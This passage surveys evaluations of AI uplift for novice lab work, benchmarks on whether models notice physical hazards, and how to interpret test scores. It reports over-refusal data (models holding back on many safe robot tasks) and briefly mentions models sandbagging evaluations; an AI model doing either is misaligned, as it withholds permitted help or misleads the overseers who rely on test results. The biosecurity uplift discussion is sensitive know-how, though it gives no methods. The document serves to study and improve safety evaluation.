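Most forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. If 27% of the group with models had succeeded, that would have been about 21 people, but only four did. However, every predicted ratio in the last column falls inside the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so we can't tell from the trial whether the forecasters were also wrong about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances.

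Virologists made the least accurate predictions, mainly because they expected 30% of people to succeed without any model. One possible reason is that specialists' knowledge has become tacit, so they forget how much they once had to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the others could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They therefore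 regarded a laboratory trial as relevant evidence, but a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk.

They expected slow progress. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

### How the participants used the models

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, so they missed the help a model can give from a photograph of something a beginner can't describe.

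Hong and colleagues checked the cell culture results for signs that the trial had underestimated the models because people used them badly, and found none. Neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could have hidden a real benefit, and the estimate for heavier use was too imprecise to rule one out.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or telling whether cells look healthy, better than text. That fits the earlier evidence that text conveys movement and exact position poorly. Because both groups had YouTube, the trial measured what models add for someone who can already watch demonstrations. A novice with only written sources might gain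 more or less from a model.

Between the second week and the eighth, people with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so task difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the first group's disappointment.

In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that it is still unclear whether such trials overstate or understate a model's real-world effect. They may understate it because, over several months, users could become more skilled at prompting and other developers could build helpful tools around a model. But Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, which somebody working alone would have to obtain first,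 so the trial may also overstate the effect.

### Smaller hands-on studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

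On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the total with o1 rose to four of five. The paper gives the total without o1 as three of five, but its own counts for that group add up to two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study too small for a statistically significant result and say only that its results are consistent with uplift.

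The pilot's observations are more useful than its scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce video and sound as well as text, but most found this distracting and went back to written instructions. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. It lacked information about the machines in this particular laboratory and filled in the details from what such machines are generally like. The researchers report that switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but some users then complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

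Based on this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, since a task that most people can manage anyway leaves no room to detect uplift. But the Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If hardly anyone succeeds even with a model, the trial can detect a very large effect but will probably miss a modest one.

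Their other main suggestion, to split the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, would help with this. In the Active Site trial, someone who had not succeeded at cell culture could not go on to virus production, so the trial provides little evidence about whether that person could have done the later task. Independent segments would give every participant a chance at every skill and show more precisely where models help, but they would not show whether anyone could do the whole job.

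Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should abandon formal statistical tests, because people vary too much and studies will be too small. Detailed observation is valuable, as the red button shows. But without comparing success rates, an evaluator could not tell a model that helps a lot from one that only keeps people busy. Active Site has also shown that a trial with more than 150 people is possible.

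The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report states that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from a model. Hong and colleagues cite that report among earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as few and either short or small (ten people or fewer). The Institute's finding is a reason not to treat the Active Site result as a general rule about novices and models.

Still, success with a model doesn't prove uplift, because people might have succeeded without it. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group managed cell culture, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Without that group, the study would have shown only that about 69% of people with models succeeded at cell culture, and readers might have credited the models with all of those successes.

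### What went wrong in the cloning task

Before the trial, the researchers expected models to help most with molecular cloning. In planning the trial, they assumed that 58.5% of people would succeed at it without models and 85.5% with them. Instead, cloning was the only one of the five tasks on which the group with models did worse. Hong and colleagues partly attribute this to the models' errors, since cloning required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, which they often did incorrectly. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct at about the same rate.

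Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much these mistakes mattered. They concentrated on one step done at a desk before any bench work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A model should have been most useful at this step, since everything it needed was in the text of the sequences.

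In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, and 12 completed the task. On those figures, 44 people had the right materials but failed, which looks like a severe shortage of manual skill.

However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to check which pieces each person actually used in their last attempt. Their revised count gives a different picture of where people failed:

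| Outcome for the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On their last attempt, 31 people started with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed and 12 succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% rate based on the original count.

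Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because those who chose wrongly might also have made mistakes at the bench. People who chose well may have been more careful or more able in general. As a rough estimate, if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

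The numbers are consistent with both explanations. Bad advice ruined more cloning attempts than poor execution did, so the trial is weaker evidence for a hands-on barrier than it first seemed. But most people with a workable plan still failed. These counts cover only the group with models. They help explain why models did not give that group an advantage in cloning, but they don't show what the internet group did wrong.

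Wrong advice is the sort of fault that developers can fix, but a shortage of manual skill might persist as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that these models handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Novices write many poor prompts, so the second improvement may matter as much as the first. Both improvements are reasons to expect more uplift in a new trial, but no one has yet shown that a model that chooses the right DNA pieces gets more people to the end of the sequence.

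In such a trial, a notebook entry showing what a person used is a better measure of whether they knew what to do than whether they requested the correct materials, because someone who asked for half the set could pass the request measure without knowing. Using the notebook entries nearly halved the number of people who appeared to have a sound plan.

### The argument over the tacit-knowledge barrier

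In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the know-how barrier is real and that AI does not remove it. She says that written instructions, whether a person or an AI writes them, leave out the know-how of the people who developed the procedure, and that they must be adapted to each laboratory's equipment, materials and staff.

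Her main evidence is historical. The Soviet Union sent a biological weapon developed at one institute to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory received detailed protocols and samples but still took five years to succeed, and it filled the gaps in its knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work alongside its staff.

On her account, individuals have some of the know-how and may not be aware of what they know. A team has knowledge that no single member has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. More is built into how an organisation runs its work. No one person can have all of this, so an assistant that passes on laboratory tips would supply only a small part. This know-how goes beyond Collins's somatic knowledge and is closer to what he calls collective knowledge.

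Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also says that novices cannot tell good AI advice from bad. The cloning results support this, since 27 people used the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempt. But this problem matters less as models make fewer mistakes, because a novice doesn't need to be able to judge advice to benefit from following it when it is right. She replies that even faultless instructions don't give people the skill to carry them out. The 17 people who failed with a workable plan support that, though the trial cannot show whether a few more weeks of practice would have been enough.

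Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio, object to treating all know-how as one barrier. The important question for security, in their view, is whether a dangerous outcome requires judgement that takes years to acquire. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only basic laboratory skills, that good training material is easy to find, and that many procedures still work when the person doing them makes mistakes.

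The Active Site trial allows a rough check on the estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques alone in weeks. Within eight weeks, about 80% of participants passed the test on measuring small volumes, though so few passed in the first days that the researchers added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. Participants did well enough at cell culture that Hong and colleagues questioned whether learning it depends as heavily on a mentor as people assume.

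Cloning and virus production fit the optimistic account less well, with success rates between 12% and 18%. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to run a complete protocol without missing a step takes weeks to months, so eight weeks may have been too short. A longer trial could test this. A steady rise in success rates would support their account, while levelling off at a low figure would mean that participants lacked something practice alone doesn't supply.

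Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed than SecureBio. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they conclude from examples of model capabilities that models could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. The trial gives a reason to doubt how useful that guidance was at the time. Over eight weeks, models with their safety classifiers off guided 77 people, four of whom completed a simplified, harmless set of tasks.

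The two sides disagree partly because they describe different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is concerned with everything needed to produce and use a weapon, including stages long after the first laboratory success. Jia and colleagues ask whether someone without training could learn to follow a laboratory protocol. Active Site tested part of the second question. Its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a higher success rate in a future trial would not refute most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Her Soviet example concerns a state trying to manufacture a weapon in a factory, and it provides little evidence about how much skill a smaller and cruder attempt would need.

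The trial undermines the habit of treating a novice's failure as proof of missing manual skill. Participants lacked some somatic knowledge, but anyone who knew the answers could have told them much of what they were missing. In cloning, the most common problem was a wrong choice that a better-informed assistant could have corrected in a sentence. To know how long a barrier will last, an evaluator has to find out whether people were stopped by a lack of physical skill or by a lack of information that could be put into words. The notebooks were more useful for this than the pass rates.

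### Experts and automated laboratories

A result for novices also gives little assurance about people who already have laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers may get more from the same model because they ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. They cite recent projects in which scientists worked successfully with AI systems. If the novices struggled because they could not recognise bad advice, an experienced person using the same 2025 models might have gained considerably more.

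Trials that could measure this are harder to design. The METR post gives the example of a team of experts using AI to develop something new. Such teams are harder to recruit than students, and there is no existing procedure for judging whether they have succeeded. The work would also need closer oversight, because a skilled team's progress on a dangerous problem is itself a risk. The post recommends starting pilots now, before the results are needed.

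Automation also changes the question, because a machine can do some of the work that a novice cannot do by hand. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user asks in ordinary language for an experiment, and AI agents plan it and direct the instruments that carry it out. In demonstrations, the system improved a process for making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA, and read the message back.

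Turner points out that the system reduces the practical skill its user needs but still relies on other people's skill. Humans built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials, restocked supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals. The researchers did not test whether a novice could use the system to do anything dangerous.

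In an automated laboratory, the people who built and maintain the equipment have much of the somatic knowledge that the person making the request would otherwise need. A trial that gives novices a chatbot and hand tools would not measure what they could do there. For a model that will have access to automated equipment, the evaluator would need to test the person, the model and the machines together, and record every time staff had to help.

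## Testing whether a model notices physical danger

The laboratory trials tested whether a model gives someone too much help. A model can also cause harm by helping with an ordinary task and overlooking a danger in it. The request may sound harmless because the danger comes from how hot or heavy something is, how far someone has to reach, or who is standing nearby.

Suppose a woman tells a robot to put her coffee on the low table. The coffee is hot, and her two-year-old is standing beside the table. The robot puts the cup near the edge, the child pulls it over, and the coffee scalds him. She asked for nothing harmful, and the robot did exactly what she said.

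A text-only check can't tell whether an instruction is safe when that depends on facts about the room that the text leaves out. A filter that looks for harmful wording would allow this instruction to move a cup of coffee. A language model that reasons about the sentence could do better, since people write a lot about hot drinks and small children. But the sentence doesn't mention the child or how hot the coffee is, so the model could only ask, or choose a safer spot just in case. If it asked about children every time someone wanted a cup moved, its owner would probably switch the check off.

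Some dangers can be recognized from the request alone. Anyone who knows that steam builds up inside an eggshell until the egg bursts can tell that "Microwave this egg" is dangerous. A camera would help a model with the coffee example but not with the egg, so testers should score the two kinds of failure separately.

In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model makes decisions from the instruction alone. They paired robot instructions with generated scenes of homes, workplaces and public places. On single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made a fully correct decision 50.3% of the time with the instruction and the image, 32.3% with only the instruction, and 13.2% with only the image. On tasks that followed a robot through several images, the model's score fell from 57.4% to 22.2% when it had only the instruction.

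### Looking for danger in the model's activity

A model might represent a danger internally even if its answer doesn't mention it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to look for such representations in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*. They compared openly harmful instructions, such as "ignite the curtain", with harmlessly worded ones that are dangerous to carry out, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. They call the second group "physical jailbreaks", although the person giving the instruction need not be trying to get past any safeguard.

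The first dataset had 600 household instructions, of which 300 were safe, 113 openly harmful and 187 physically dangerous. The models were mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained only to separate safe instructions from openly harmful ones detected just 20% to 33% of the physically dangerous ones. The models therefore represent the two kinds of danger differently, and a detector built for harmful text will miss many physical hazards.

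Probes trained on both sorts classified 86% to 88% of the instructions correctly and wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the safe ones. However, a simple classifier based only on which words appeared was right 79.8% of the time, so much of the probes' success could have come from vocabulary.

To remove that shortcut, Wang and colleagues combined 48 household objects with 38 places to put them. They kept only objects and places that appeared in both safe and dangerous instructions, so only the combination could reveal the danger. They scored the results with AUC, the chance that a method rates a random dangerous instruction as riskier than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the word classifier now scored 0.497.

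A probe on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.905. But it also scored 0.735 after the researchers reassigned the labels without regard to physics, so it could memorise combinations. When they tested it only on combinations it had not seen in training, it scored 0.718 with the real labels and 0.398 with the reassigned ones. The 0.718 is the best estimate of how much the probe recovered about physical danger. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose which layer to probe using all the combinations.

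They also asked Qwen2.5 models to label 2,000 of these instructions as safe or unsafe. The models caught 87% to 97% of the dangerous instructions but also flagged 71% to 89% of the safe ones. The probe caught 69% of the dangerous instructions and flagged 35% of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the activity contains a usable signal that the models' answers don't reliably reflect.

The comparison favours the probe, which had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same collection. The models had no examples and could reply only "safe" or "unsafe", without reasoning first. A current model allowed to reason before answering might do much better. The researchers also didn't edit the activity to see whether the models use this signal when they plan. The labels came from a hand-written table of physical mechanisms, and the paper gives no human score.

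Even if its results are accurate, the probe is far from practical as an alarm. If 10 in every 1,000 household instructions were dangerous, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly stop about 345 safe ones. It also could not detect the child beside the coffee table, because its only input is the instruction.

### Finding a way out of a burning building

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo et al., 2026) tested whether high success rates can hide dangerous choices. Each model attempted each task 100 times. In the first tasks, the model had to draw a route around obstacles on a text map. GPT-5 succeeded every time when the map was complete.

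The researchers then marked some squares as unknown. On one map, every route to the goal crossed at least one unknown square. A model could treat unknown squares as passable and draw a route, or treat them as blocked and report that no route existed. GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer in 93% of runs, but its failures included diagonal moves, which the rules prohibited. A robot that made such a move could clip the corner of an obstacle.

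In the safety tasks, a model had to choose one of four directions during a fire. All five language models chose the exit every time in the simple version. In the harder version, the user added that important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 98%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 67% and Llama 3 8B to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user towards the thesis materials in 32 runs, and in one run it sent them to a server room that the scenario had never mentioned.

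The safety tasks also included three tests of tracking which way someone is facing. Across all five tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 93% and GPT-5 averaged 96%. From these averages alone, a reader could not tell that one model sent people the wrong way in a third of the harder fire runs while the other never did.

The 32% figure comes from 100 runs of a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often the model would make this mistake in other fire scenarios. Han and colleagues also point out that the newer Gemini model did worse than the older one, but that comparison rests on the same small base of one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly had the relevant knowledge, since it always chose the exit when the prompt didn't mention the thesis. Mentioning the thesis drew the model away from the fact that mattered, as an extra detail did in the car wash example.

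### Benchmarks for robots, laboratories and homes

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can recognise physical risks and respect a robot's limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which started from hospital injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. Given a written scenario and four possible injuries, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Models were less accurate at judging whether a proposed action would make things better or worse, and the best score was 74%. They also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

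Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether a model can apply a robot's limits to what it sees. For example, a robot might be able to lift 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing over 20 kilograms. The model has to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up, which requires estimating weight by eye. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the pictures. For the best models, limits involving the shape and type of the robot's gripper were among the hardest, and people rarely write down this sort of bodily knowledge.

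Those models date from 2025. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of refusing unsafe actions, predicting whether a task is possible and asking a person for help when uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the test does not yet cover timed faults or disturbances that change as the robot works.

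*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also reports progress: Google DeepMind's newest robotics model beat other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), rules out safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport.

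*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios with open-ended tasks. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none covered more than 70% of what the answer key required. They were weakest on mistakes in handling equipment and materials, averaging 52.9%. All these models are at least a generation old.

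Household benchmarks also test timing. In IS-Bench, an agent plans chores in 161 simulated scenes with 388 risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that software can check, immediately before a risky step, whether the agent has already made that step safe. A plan to put down hot coffee and then move a child away would fail, even though it includes both steps.

Cui and colleagues' benchmark has the most recent scores, and it covers homes and other places. In single-image tasks, a model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. To be fully correct, it must make the right choice, identify the risk and propose workable steps. The table shows results for these tasks. Its last column is the share of safe tasks that the model refused, questioned or restricted.

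| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it should not have | Held back when the task was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 0.4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 7.0% | 17.4% |

The leading models rarely went ahead when they should not have. They more often erred by holding back on safe tasks, which they did over 40% of the time. A tester who counted only missed dangers would rank the larger Qwen model first, although it interfered with most of the safe tasks.

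A model can also notice a danger and still handle it badly. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response in 72.6% of the single-image tasks, and in 69.6% it also passed the check on identifying the risk. It passed both of these checks and the final one, on what to do next, in 56.1%. It therefore failed the final check in about a fifth of the tasks where it had passed the first two. GPT-5 graded the explanations and proposed steps, and agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample.

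### Knowing a hazard and raising it

A low score on any of these benchmarks could mean that a model doesn't know about a hazard, or that it knows but doesn't mention it. As the coffee example suggests, a tester can tell which by showing the model a picture of the room and asking three questions in separate conversations, so that one question can't remind the model of the answer to another.

| Question | What a good answer shows |
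|---|---|
| Could fresh coffee injure a two-year-old? | The model knows about the hazard |
| What could go wrong in this room? | It can find the hazard when someone asks it to look |
| Where should I put this cup? | It raises the hazard without a reminder |

If a model fails the first question in several wordings, it may well lack the knowledge. If it passes the first two and then recommends the edge of the low table, it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Most hazard benchmarks resemble the first two questions because they offer a list of injuries or ask the model to find risks. Cui and colleagues' benchmark also has the model pick from a set of safety responses, which signals that something may be wrong.

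In the laboratory tests, Zhou and colleagues found that hints on the multiple-choice questions raised one small model's accuracy by almost 23 points but barely helped the leading models, which probably already had the relevant knowledge. Yet those models left hazards out of their own lists. When the researchers required longer lists, most models covered more of the answer key, so their first lists had omitted some hazards they could identify. This resembles the gap between how models rate words and which properties they list unprompted. List length also distorted the ranking, since GPT-4o-mini came first when length was unrestricted but fell behind GPT-4o when both had to name the same number of hazards.

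For household tasks the gap may be much larger. SafeAgentBench is a set of 750 simulated chores, 450 of them hazardous, from which Wang and colleagues drew their first 600 instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents planning these chores rejected only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models directly whether an instruction was safe, the models flagged 85% to 96% of the physically dangerous ones, though they also flagged 25% to 39% of the safe tasks. The two results come from different models. Even so, much of models' knowledge about household hazards probably goes unused when they plan.

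If models know about physical dangers but fail to use that knowledge, reminders and extra reasoning should help, and in several studies they did. Jindal and colleagues found that models, especially smaller ones, broke a robot's physical limits less often when given more time to reason. They then trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples in which it listed every object in a picture and checked each against the stated limit. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the leading models they tested. Two hundred pictures are too few to teach a model what most objects weigh, so the training probably taught it to check each object using knowledge it already had. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the original ASIMOV benchmark, also reports better safety scores when a model receives a written set of rules.

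Some remedies did little or had drawbacks. Letting models look up reference material often lowered their scores on LabSafety Bench. On IS-Bench, prompting agents to reason about safety made their plans safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

Safety training can have a similar drawback. Cui and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 40,000 examples. As the table shows, the larger model became much less likely to go ahead with a dangerous single-image task, but it also held back on more of the safe ones. In the longer tasks, it handed control to a person in 55.6% of cases where the robot could have fixed the problem itself, up from 7.1% before training. To detect this excess caution, a tester needs safe versions of the dangerous tasks, such as the same cup and low table with no child in the room.

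## Deciding what a test result says about safety

Tests of dangerous skills, like tests of whether a model notices hazards, can mislead in two directions. They can give false reassurance by making a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is, or raise a false alarm by making it look more so.

A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is reassuring, as is a high score on a test of noticing hazards. But the high score could give false reassurance, because a model might list every danger in a room when asked and still put coffee within a child's reach.

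Tests of the same model can produce both false reassurance and false alarms. Suppose testers ask a model to explain how to replace the bearings in a bicycle wheel, as a harmless stand-in for a more dangerous manual job. The model leaves out the grease, but would add that step if a user asked whether the instructions were complete, so failing it for the omission would give false reassurance. The model also lacks information about how a correctly adjusted wheel should feel in the hand. Testers who gave its written steps full marks and concluded that it could guide a beginner through the whole job would raise a false alarm.

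### Why a model might score low

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes capability test scores as typically lower bounds on what a model can do, since a motivated user may put more effort into eliciting its capabilities than the testers did.

Sometimes one added sentence is enough to turn an agent's wrong answer into a right one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026), a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave five leading agents the records that a real laboratory had at each of 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The researchers then retested five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each prompt that pointed to evidence the agent already had, and GPT-6 Astra got all five right.

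In one of these cases, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. When GPT-6 Astra was instructed, in the added sentence, to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. That is plausible for these five decisions, though the researchers ran each one only once with the hint, and their company sells tasks of this kind. They also knew the answers when they wrote the hints. An experienced biologist might think of such a hint without knowing the answer, but a beginner probably wouldn't. The original low score could therefore be about right when beginners use the model but falsely reassuring when experts do.

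The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on whom the testers are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether their elicitation matches what potential attackers could do. It gave one framework 75% on this point. The framework tied elicitation to attackers' resources and listed techniques such as extra training and connecting the model to tools, but gave little detail about those resources.

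Testers can also give a model more computing power while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this with larger token budgets and repeated attempts, but calls its results a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might do better. A score that barely rises with extra computing power is also hard to interpret. The gains were small on HealthBench, a set of health questions. The paper suggests that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the software around them may not have suited the task, or the grading model may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones.

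A low score can also come from the test's format, as with the spatial problems that a model could solve by drawing but not in words. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of safety benchmarks on six leading chat models and found that scores depended on the format. Splitting a task into parts and combining the results also lowered their safety scores, but the paper notes that the multiple-choice format may have caused some of that drop.

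Other low scores are accurate for the model alone but understate what it can do with help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a cyberattack benchmark can understate the risk if a model gets stuck at a point that a person could easily get past. Similarly, a model that can't judge whether a bearing is too tight could still help a mechanic who can, or a robot with a force sensor.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

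### How much a failed test should reassure

When a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, how reassuring that is depends on how often the test detects the skill in models that have it. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance a model has the skill. The test has a 10% false-positive rate, so it wrongly finds the skill in one in ten models that lack it.

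Suppose that of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the skill and 800 don't. A model "fails" if the test doesn't detect the skill.

| | Weak elicitation: the test catches half of real cases | Strong elicitation: it catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Models that have the skill and fail | 100 | 20 |
| Models that lack the skill and fail | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a failing model has the skill | 12% | 3% |
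| Chance that a passing model has the skill | 56% | 69% |

In general, if *p* is the probability before the test, *s* the share of real cases that the test catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

P(skill present, given a fail) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The model failed in both columns, but the weaker test leaves more than four times as much doubt. The remaining doubt also depends on the starting probability. If the evaluator had started at 50%, a fail would lower that to 36% on the weaker test and 10% on the stronger one.

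A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If a model also failed a second weak test whose mistakes were independent of the first's, the probability would fall from 12% to about 7%. If the second test missed exactly the same models as the first, perhaps because it used the same prompts, the probability would stay at 12%.

Several models can fail on the same items. In LabBench, all five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 marking criteria. Based on their scores, they would have had only about 60 misses in common if their failures had been independent and every criterion equally hard. Some criteria are harder than others, which explains part of the difference, but five failures on the same item are still much weaker evidence than five independent failures.

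The evaluator also has to weigh the burden of safeguards against the harm they would prevent. Suppose safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit, and releasing a model with the skill but no safeguards would cause 20 units of expected harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the skill is above 1/20, or 5%. On these invented figures, safeguards would still be justified after a fail on the weaker test, but not after a fail on the stronger one. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk does far more harm than a false alarm, which would lower the threshold further.

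Testers seldom know what share of real cases their test catches. They can estimate it roughly by running the test on models they know have the skill, such as one they have trained on a harmless version of the task. Otherwise, they should show how their conclusion about safety changes across a range of plausible values for that share.

### What a high score leaves out

A high score on a written test may cover just one part of a job. Take the bicycle wheel again, with another set of invented numbers. A beginner has to plan the work and order the right parts, then remove the old bearings without damaging the wheel, then adjust the new ones by feel. Without a model, 70% of beginners manage the planning. Of those, 30% manage the removal, and 25% of the people who get that far manage the adjustment. The share who finish is

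0.70 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 5.3%

A model that is very good at planning raises the first figure to 90%:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 6.8%

The model adds 20 percentage points on a test of planning but 1.5 over the whole job. Even perfect planning would bring the total for the whole job to only 7.5%. Testers who took the planning score as a measure of the whole job would raise a false alarm.

But a model may also help with the manual steps. If the same model could look at photographs of the wheel and raise the second and third figures to 50% and 45%, about 20% of beginners would finish, almost four times as many as without it. A tester who assumed that text can't help with manual work would then give false reassurance. The calculation depends on accurate figures for the steps that the written test left out, and those have to come from watching people work.

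*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests planning for laboratory work, has the same limits. Models plan how to assemble DNA, and a simulator checks whether the plan would work. According to the paper, the simulator can't capture every variation in materials and handling, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether models improve results in a real laboratory. Each model also answers only once, while a scientist could ask again after a failed attempt. The simplified simulator could overstate a model's ability, and the single attempt could understate it.

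The International AI Safety Report calls the difference between tests and real use the "evaluation gap". It describes benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models made mistakes such as confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. Testers also cannot foresee every way people will use a model.

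For general use, the report suggests that tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice. For biological and chemical risks, it doesn't say whether tests overstate or understate usefulness, because evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. An evaluator therefore can't correct the test results by lowering every score.

### When questions and graders share the gap

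A test can have the same blind spot as the model. People often write questions from the same papers and manuals that models train on. If a manual doesn't mention how a well-adjusted wheel should feel, questions based on it won't either, and a model that learned from the manual can answer them all correctly. Comparing the questions with what someone does on the job, as with the bicycle chain earlier, can show what the test leaves out.

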